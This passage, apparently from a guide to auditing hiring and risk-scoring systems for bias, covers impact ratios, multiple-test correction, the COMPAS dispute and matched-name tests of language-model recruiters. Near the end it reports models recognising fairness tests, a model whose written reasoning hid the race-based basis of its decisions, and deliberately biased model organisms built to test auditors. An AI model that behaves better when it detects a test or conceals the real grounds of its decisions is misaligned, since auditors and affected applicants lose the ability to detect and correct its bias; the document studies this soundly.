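The positions where Black applicants were affected make up about a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7 percent applied to at least one affected position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives 26 percent as the share of Black applicants rather than the share of their applications.

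If applicants from every group had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. An audit that grouped the positions by occupation would have missed nearly all of these disparities. The average ratio for a whole occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it did so for Black and Asian applicants.

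This result seems to conflict with the earlier audit of pymetrics, in which academics inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model can avoid adverse impact among the people whose data was used to build it but not among later applicants, who may be quite different. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the contrast is a good reason to examine real decisions even when the vendor's development process looks careful.

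#### Correcting for many tests

Even if a tool treated everyone alike, 772 tests at the usual significance threshold would produce nearly 40 false alarms, although requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5 percent of the flagged results on average.

The correction uses *p-values*. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises in equal steps to 0.05. With five positions, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three are below their limits and count as findings. The fourth would have been significant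 on its own, but it does not count because it exceeds its limit of 0.04.

An auditor who picked one position in advance, perhaps because of a complaint, doesn't need this correction. The researchers point out that the uncorrected figures may also matter to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate, because an investigation can rule out false alarms.

When auditors compare each group with the *most selected* group, ratios slightly below 1 are normal. Even if several groups have equal chances, one will have the highest selection rate by luck, and the others will then have ratios below 1. In this data, even white applicants averaged 0.96 across the positions. The z-test also somewhat overstates the evidence when the auditor chooses the comparison group after seeing the results.

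#### The missing race data

About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers did not infer it and had no names to infer it from. Following EEOC guidance, they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so for Black applicants they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions.

They expect this to make their totals too low, since some affected applicants are uncounted and some affected positions are untested. That seems right, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if people who state their race do better or worse in the games than people who don't.

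The study also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it can't show whether the games predict performance or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate both questions. The data come from one vendor's games before 2023, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to software that reads résumés with a language model.

### Rejection from every position

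An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals are failing everywhere, which becomes a concern when many employers buy from one vendor. Among people in the pymetrics data who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendations from the software. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, the figure was 4 percent, or only about 20 people.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent of one another. As a rough illustration, if every position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, then 0.418⁴ or about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them. The observed rate was higher than the researchers' baseline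 for every number of applications.

They compared the pymetrics data with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess of such applicants in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

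This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. Real applicants differ in quality, and even separate recruiters using no software would reject some people more often than others. An excess over the independence baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but a shared vendor is only one possible cause. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality limits this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

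Some of the correlation certainly comes from reusing models and game results. Employers shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two positions using the same model got the same score twice. Pymetrics also stored each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect an applicant's later applications throughout that period.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models to simulate each of them applying everywhere. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to positions connected to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

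Whether this harms applicants overall is disputed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people without a job as a variety of algorithms would. When the first employer hires the top-ranked candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's first choice. They also doubt that getting past a screen does much good for someone who doesn't get the job.

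Their argument is convincing about the total number of jobless people, but it doesn't settle what an auditor should do about the particular people at the bottom. If a model scores someone low by mistake, for example because a tremor keeps them from playing a game properly, separate vendors might not all make the same mistake. So an auditor of a widely used tool should report the rate of total rejection beside its baseline, then look at who was rejected everywhere.

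### When the outcome is known

Selection rates leave out whether the decisions were correct. Sometimes an auditor can find out, because the borrower later repaid the loan or police arrested the released defendant again. The auditor can then compare mistakes. For a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend, the main quantities are:

- the **base rate**, *p*: the share of a group who reoffend;
- the **true-positive rate**, TPR: the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags;
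- the **false-positive rate**, FPR: the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway;
- the **positive predictive value**, PPV: the share of flagged people who reoffend.

A risk score is *calibrated* if the predicted risk matches the actual rate in every group. For example, in each group, about 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent risk of reoffending do reoffend. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups is a rough equivalent for a tool that only flags people or doesn't flag them.

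It seems reasonable to want all of these to be equal across groups. But when base rates differ, they generally can't be. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool that has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged, of whom 80% reoffend | 375 | 150 |
| Flagged by mistake | 75 | 30 |
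| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 75 ÷ 500 = 15% | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as such a person in group B. The steps in the table combine into one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship to explain the dispute over COMPAS, described below. If PPV and TPR are the same for both groups but *p* differs, FPR must differ too.

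The developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. The tool could flag more people in group B until its rate also reaches 15 percent. Group B would then have 120 false flags and 120 correct ones, so a flag would be right 80 percent of the time in group A but only 50 percent in group B. The developer could also lower group A's rate to 3.75 percent while keeping flags equally reliable, but then the tool would catch only 15 percent of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60 percent of group B's.

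Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly. Giving both groups the same average score overall would also conflict with calibration, because a calibrated score must average to each group's base rate, which is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

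### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics became well known because of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It compared their scores with arrest records over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

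Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore interpret the score in about the same way for both groups. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica's comparison ignored the difference in base rates of reoffending, which were about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

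ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right, but ProPublica calculated how many of the people who had not reoffended were wrongly flagged, while Northpointe calculated how many of the flagged people had reoffended. Putting the base rates, the reliability of the flags and the share of reoffenders caught into the formula gives false-positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent, almost exactly what ProPublica counted.

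Northpointe's defence shows that the gap in false positives isn't, by itself, evidence that COMPAS misjudged individual Black defendants, because any reasonably calibrated score with one cut-off will tend to produce more false positives in the group with the higher base rate. But if a judge detains people because of the score, the harm from its mistakes still falls more heavily on Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. The court can choose to change the cut-off or what happens to people above it.

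A calibrated score can also fail to distinguish between high-risk and low-risk members of a group. If 20 percent of group B has the predicted outcome, a score that gives every member a risk of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated for that group. A lender could use such a score to refuse a whole neighbourhood, including residents who would certainly have repaid.

Both sides also relied on arrests as a measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between the groups. Some flags counted as correct would then reflect policing more than behaviour, and comparing error rates based on the same records could not reveal this.

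An employer can see how the people it hired performed, but not how rejected applicants would have, so it can't count how many good candidates a hiring tool screened out. An auditor could ask the employer to advance a small random sample of low-scoring applicants and follow their progress. Without data like this, claims about equal error rates in hiring depend on guesses about how rejected applicants would have performed.

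### Small groups and combined groups

Testing race and sex separately can miss people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. *Gender Shades* found its largest error rates among darker-skinned women. An invented hiring tool shows how completely the totals can hide such a problem:

| Selected, of 100 in each group | Men | Women | Total by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
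| White | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Total by sex | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The impact ratios for race and for sex are both 1.0, but the ratio for Black women compared with Black men or white women is 0.67.

In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found hardly any adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 positions adversely affecting women and one adversely affecting men. When they combined sex with race, they found that Black women had sent 44 percent of their applications to positions that adversely affected Black women, and Black men had sent 35 percent of theirs to positions that adversely affected Black men. Both shares are higher than the 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole, perhaps partly because splitting the data creates more and smaller groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate among them.

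Splitting the data also leaves fewer people in each group. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations, so an employer with 1,200 applicants has an average of 50 in each, and far fewer in some. Ferrara points out that a fixed threshold such as four-fifths then produces false alarms in small groups, where ratios vary widely by chance, and misses real disparities in large ones.

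An auditor can work out beforehand what size of gap the data could reveal. The table assumes two groups of equal size and selection rates near 50 percent:

| Applicants in each group | Smallest gap that would be significant | Gap that the test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

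If an audit covers 20 people in each of two groups, a tool could select 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and the audit would probably find "no significant disparity". That phrase is misleading unless the report also gives the smallest gap the audit could have found. Ferrara proposes calculating this minimum gap for every group and treating results below it as undecided.

For small groups he replaces the usual test with *Bayesian* methods, which start from a range of plausible selection rates and narrow it as data come in. A simple version starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For the employer who selected 10 of 20 from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, it gives a probability of just over 80 percent that the second group's underlying rate is lower, and about 60 percent that the impact ratio is below 0.8. These probabilities are more useful than "not significant",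 since an employer might reasonably look into a problem that is more likely than not. When data are scarce, they depend on the starting assumption, so the auditor has to state it.

If even that leaves too much doubt, the auditor can collect data over a longer period or combine positions that use the same model and settings. Both carry the risks of pooling, so the auditor should check that the periods or positions are similar before combining them. The auditor can also read the individual files instead of counting outcomes, which may reveal a cause that a statistical test on 15 people could not.

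### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mostly on what the decision does to people and on what the auditor can find out afterwards.

| Decision | Measure to start with | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting applicants for a job | Selection rates and impact ratio for each position, with a range | Nobody knows how the rejected would have performed |
| Renewing benefits or accounts that nearly everyone keeps | Refusal rates for each group | The impact ratio will look good whatever happens |
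| Flagging people for a fraud inquiry or detention | False-positive rates, with the PPV beside them | Different base rates, and records that reflect past policing or inspection |
| Finding patients who need treatment | The share of people in need whom the tool misses | Under-diagnosed patients are missing from the records of need |
| Giving a judge or lender a risk score to interpret | Calibration within each group | A crude score can be calibrated and still treat good risks badly |
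| Ranking candidates when recruiters open only the first 20 | Each group's chance of reaching the top 20 | Average scores may be nearly equal |
| Screening for many employers with one vendor's models | Impact ratios by position, and total rejection against its baseline | Pooled figures, and real differences between applicants |

The most important measure for a fraud flag depends on how the flag is used. If it leads to a request for one more document, a few extra false positives may be tolerable, and the agency will care more about whether flags are reliable. If it stops someone's rent money, the agency should look first at the false-positive rate.

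With this many measures available, a company and its critics can almost always each find one that supports their view of whether a tool is fair. The criteria written at the start should therefore name the main measure and the groups. Where privacy allows, publishing the counts for each group and position lets readers calculate other measures themselves.

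## Testing a system with matched inputs

A matched-input test gives a system inputs that are alike except for a group signal, such as a name, and compares the outputs. An auditor can use it to find out whether the system reacts to an applicant's group. A gap in real applicants' outcomes doesn't show this, because the applicants also differ in other ways.

### A field experiment on 108 employers

The usual model for such tests is the experiment on human employers that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics data. Kline, Rose and Walters described it in 2022 in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications. In each pair, they randomly gave one application a distinctively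 Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also randomized the school, work history, age and résumé layout, so the applications in a pair differed in other ways too, but those with Black names and those with white names were alike on average.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. With this many applications, chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that almost certainly discriminated against Black names. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

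The experiment measured only the first response to an application. Kline and colleagues point out that such a test can miss bias that appears later in hiring, or bias against people with stronger or weaker qualifications than the invented applicants. They also doubt that this evidence would be enough to win a discrimination case, though it could help a regulator decide which companies to investigate.

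### Running the test on software

Software is easier to test than an employer, because an auditor can send it exact copies of a résumé thousands of times without arousing suspicion. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Take real or realistic inputs and make versions that differ only in the group signal. Use many names for each group, since with one name per group a reaction to "Emily" looks the same as a reaction to women.
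2. Assign names to résumés at random. If the system ranks candidates, randomise the order in which they appear too.
3. Use the model, instructions and settings that the employer uses.
4. Run some inputs again unchanged, to see how often the output changes anyway.
5. Compare the outputs within each pair and test whether luck could explain the difference.

The unchanged runs matter because language models often give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7 percent of identical reruns, and in 17.9 percent when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. If swapping names changes 9 percent of that agent's answers, the names may have had no effect. Researchers call the rate of change between identical runs the *noise floor*. Turning a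 model's randomness setting to zero lowers this rate but doesn't reliably eliminate it.

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual significance test is *McNemar's test*. It ignores pairs in which both applicants get the same answer and counts the two kinds of split: *b* pairs in which only the applicant with the white name advances, and *c* pairs in which only the applicant with the Black name does. Random instability should produce about as many of one as of the other. The test measures how far they are from equal:

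χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs. The model advanced only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap is 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. In a smaller test where the model advanced only one name in about the same share of pairs, the gap would have to be larger to be significant, about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and about 6 points with 100.

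### What a gap does and doesn't show

If the pairs are properly matched, a significant gap shows that the system responds to the signal. Kline and colleagues argue that in US law this is evidence of disparate treatment, whatever the employer's motive.

The size of the gap is a poor measure of disparities among real applicants. The invented warehouse tool that advances only people with a forklift licence would show no gap, because changing "John" to "Joan" doesn't affect its decisions, yet it advances men one and a half times as often as women. A test with swapped names also could not have revealed the adverse impact in the pymetrics data, because those models scored how people played games.

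To know how much a difference in scores between matched inputs matters, the auditor also needs records of real decisions. A model may score applicants very differently depending on their names, but this does no harm if the employer deletes names before scoring, unless other details reveal the same information. A difference of only a point or so can change the outcome for many applicants if hundreds of them are within a point of the cut-off.

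### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues closely followed the design of the employer experiment. They asked 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and say whether a candidate should get a phone screen for one of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair were identical apart from their names. These are the results for five of the models, in percentage points:

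| Model | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white names, by about as much as the human employers had. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. For GPT-5.4 mini, neither gap was distinguishable from zero.

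The researchers suggest that companies changed how they train models after 2023, first overcorrecting and then moving towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test this explanation, and they included only one model from the older generation.

Their prompts were also quite bare, which may matter a great deal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models with little more than a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then kept the instruction and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude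 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, changing the group signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in open models by locating the patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and holding them at a neutral midpoint. This method requires white-box access.

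### Why studies disagree about which group is favoured

The model's age and the realism of the prompt explain some of the disagreement, but the kind of output matters too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models by asking them to estimate salaries instead of choosing whom to interview. Each of 2,484 résumés had 12 versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent. So a model could favour women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest paying them less.

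The results also depend on how the test signals a user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. They indicated the user's race by a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American English. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Across the study, changing the signal for the same group affected the answers more than changing the group did. Dialect had the least in common with the other signals, perhaps because it changes the wording of the whole question. An audit based on names therefore can't show how a model treats people who write in a dialect.

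The *format of the question* may also have an effect. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide charitable aid, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about twice the largest effect of race, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal.

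They also nearly reported a bias that didn't exist. After they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose about a third of a point, but the applications with Black names happened to be weaker. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

Some studies find no bias. Young and Matthews gave cases of patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the models' estimates of pain severity differed between groups by less than one point out of ten. The results on opioids were less precise, and the first of their two studies could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected responses far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the configuration, the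 same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

Most of the gaps in these studies are small, and each is specific to the model, prompt, signal and question tested, so averaging them into one figure for the bias of language models would be a mistake. An employer that wants to know whether its own tool is biased has to test it as configured, and test it again when the model, prompt, signal or question changes.

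### Everyday choices by AI agents

Most of this work concerns hiring and medicine, but people also ask AI agents to shop, book and write messages for them. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias across everyday activities. They took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts Americans' daily activities into 17 categories. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose between the options while playing 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology.

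The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently, across all 17 categories. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for white, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. In nearly half of the scenarios, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. An agent that repeatedly assumes a Native American user prefers to phone or text could leave that user with fewer written records for a later refund or appeal.

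The atlas can't show how common such biases are, because the researchers were searching for them. When a scenario produced no gap, the model could write up to three replacements. The inputs also weren't fully matched, because GPT-5.4 gave the characters in each group their own backgrounds and personalities and may have introduced some stereotypes in doing so. Two other models mostly reproduced the pattern, but they used the same characters. An agent playing a member of a group may also behave differently from one serving a real user.

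The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of scenarios and asked which one more deserved a review, collecting 8,010 choices. Socialising before a job interview ranked first and extending a child's bedtime reading ranked last. People gave priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases in which a whole group acted alike. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology. Individuals agreed only slightly more often than chance, choosing the same scenario 53 percent of the time rather than 50 percent.

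Some participants let a stereotype pass because they believed it. When female characters more often set off a siren because of a stranger at the door, one participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it suited women. Like the workshop participants who overlooked a tampered search ranking, members of the public will miss some problems, though they can also point auditors to neglected ones. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting opinions alongside the ranking and including people from the groups concerned.

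### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant cares less about averages than about whether the software would have decided differently for someone from another group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to check this. The auditor lists the features that reveal group membership, changes them to the values of the advantaged group, and has the system score the application again. The difference between the two scores is the *counterfactual shift*. The method flags the decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off.

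In one example, a woman over 40 from a racial minority scored 28.1 and was rejected. Changing her sex, age group and race raised her score to 66.3, which would have advanced her. The method also lists what contributed to the difference, but the effects it lists for sex, age and race add up to only 21.5 of the 38 points. The list comes from a simplified copy of the scoring model, so the auditor should trust it less than the two scores.

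Barach used US census records rather than hiring data, treated a high income as being hired, and trained a scoring model that took sex, race and age group directly as inputs. Changing these inputs reversed 8 percent of the decisions, and 0.9 percent of people were rejected who would otherwise have advanced. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of these people, compared with 6 percent if reviewers chose cases by group membership. Finding 80 percent of them would require reviewing 34 percent of all decisions.

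The headline accuracy means that a randomly chosen reversed decision has a larger shift than a randomly chosen unreversed one 96 percent of the time. Because the method itself determines which decisions count as reversed, this shows only that large shifts tend to cross the cut-off. It doesn't show that the method finds independently confirmed discrimination.

An auditor with limited time also needs a threshold for how large a shift to investigate. Barach reports, without giving figures, that a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, and recommends setting it anew for each deployment using a sample of labelled cases. A vendor's standard threshold could therefore flag too many harmless cases for one employer's reviewers and miss real problems at another. Commercial tools may also never receive an applicant's sex or race, in which case the auditor has to guess which features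 stand in for them.

Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45, still well below the four-fifths threshold. The rest of the disparity came through education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate and leaves unchanged.

### Three objections

*Names signal class as well as race.* Distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, so employers might be reacting to class. If they were, names from poorer backgrounds should do worse than other names of the same race and sex. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which examines the 76 first names in their experiment, attributes nearly all the variation in employers' responses to race and sex. Employers could still assume that everyone with a Black name is poor, but this would be a racial stereotype, and Kline and colleagues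 expect courts to reject it as an excuse. This evidence concerns human employers, so an auditor of a language model should repeat the check by comparing names of the same race and sex.

*Changing only one trait can make a profile unrealistic.* Race and sex influence where people study, which clubs they join and how they describe themselves, so a résumé with only the name changed may not resemble any real person's. Adding more signals makes the profile more realistic but the result harder to interpret. Besides changing names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues gave their male versions phrases like "technical lead" and their female versions phrases like "people manager". A recruiter might reasonably offer those two candidates different salaries. The researchers separated the signals on 300 résumés. In the cases where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between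 a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the wording explained the rest.

It therefore seems best to begin with the name alone, then add other signals one at a time. Derek Mobley claims that a historically Black college can reveal an applicant's race to Workday's software. Karvonen and Marks tested colleges separately, on résumés without names, and found that models did react to such colleges, though in the applicants' favour. The auditor should also check that the system detects the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each version signalled, the models nearly always recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions but identified the white ones only 8 percent of the time.

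*Models may recognise the test and behave better.* Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four candidates who were identical except for their names, then asked what the request was for. In 89 percent of cases the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time. The models also gave equal rankings when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have been ranking equal applications equally rather than concealing bias.

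An auditor can disguise the test by mixing strong and weak applications and giving each group the same share of both. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no significant gap between groups. But in the charitable-aid study, disguising the test made the gaps several times larger. Audits should therefore include disguised tests, although there is little evidence so far that hiring audits miss a large bias because models recognize the test.

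### Would the audit have caught a bias?

A finding of no bias could mean that the system is fair or that the test is too weak. The auditor can distinguish between these by planting a known bias and checking whether the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. Their method can therefore detect large biases but could easily miss one as small as those in dispute.

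That checks the statistics, and researchers can check the auditor by deliberately training a bias into a model. They call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a *model organism*, after the mice and flies used in biology. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions with one of three biases. Some versions tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers used matched questions, with and without the relevant trait, to confirm that the training had produced each bias.

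They then had another language model audit the 163 versions in which it had. This auditor saw ten biased answers, could question the model over 15 turns, and had to report whether the model's reasoning was biased and, if so, how. It did best on race, worse on gender and worst on age. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the biased model mentioned the patient's group in its written reasoning. That is worrying because the hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested never mentioned race or gender when those traits had changed their decisions. A matched-input test can reveal such unstated biases, which an auditor who relies on explanations is likely to miss.

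Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings helped with the race bias, but one of them, which steers a model towards honest answers, made the auditor slightly worse at finding the age bias. How the researchers trained the test models also affected the results. Among the versions biased by race, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among those biased by gender, those that had stayed better at conversation revealed less. Success at finding one planted bias is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can find others. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model still behaves normally in other respects, since crude training can damage it in ways that distort the audit.

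The researchers also made the auditor's task much easier by telling it what kind of problem to look for and giving it ten examples. Someone commissioning an audit could set a harder test by giving the auditor several copies of the hiring tool, some with a planted bias and some without, and not saying which are which. This would measure how often the auditor misses a planted bias and how often it reports one that isn't there.

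## Judging whether a disparity or harm is justified

An auditor can have solid evidence that a hiring tool advances one group less often than another and still not know whether the employer has a good reason for the difference. US courts have a test for deciding this in cases against employers, and an auditor can ask the same questions about almost any system that selects people.

### Three questions from employment law

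The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than white workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because good intentions did not excuse requirements that acted as what it called "built-in headwinds".

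In 1991 Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A case now has three steps, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
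3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

The first step is to rule out gaps that come from somewhere else, such as two groups applying for different jobs. An auditor does this by comparing each group's numbers before and after every stage of hiring. If the gap appears only when recruiters read the files, the scoring model probably isn't the cause, unless the scores influenced what the recruiters read. When stages affect each other like this, the 1991 law lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

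The second step needs evidence about the job. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal rules of 1978 that contained the four-fifths rule, recognised three kinds. For a test given to forklift drivers, they would look like this:

- *Criterion-related* evidence: drivers who scored higher turn out to have fewer accidents.
- *Content* evidence: the test consists of driving a forklift.
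- *Construct* evidence: the test measures spatial judgement, and the employer has shown that the work depends on it.

A vendor's accuracy figure may provide none of these. For example, a high score from pymetrics meant that an applicant resembled the client's current staff. Only performance records could show whether high scorers did the job better.

Some employers have no evidence that a test they use to reject applicants relates to the job. Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes a trucking company that rejected women solely because of such a test, though many of them had already worked successfully as truck drivers. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, won relief for the women in 2021.

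### Two readings of the same law

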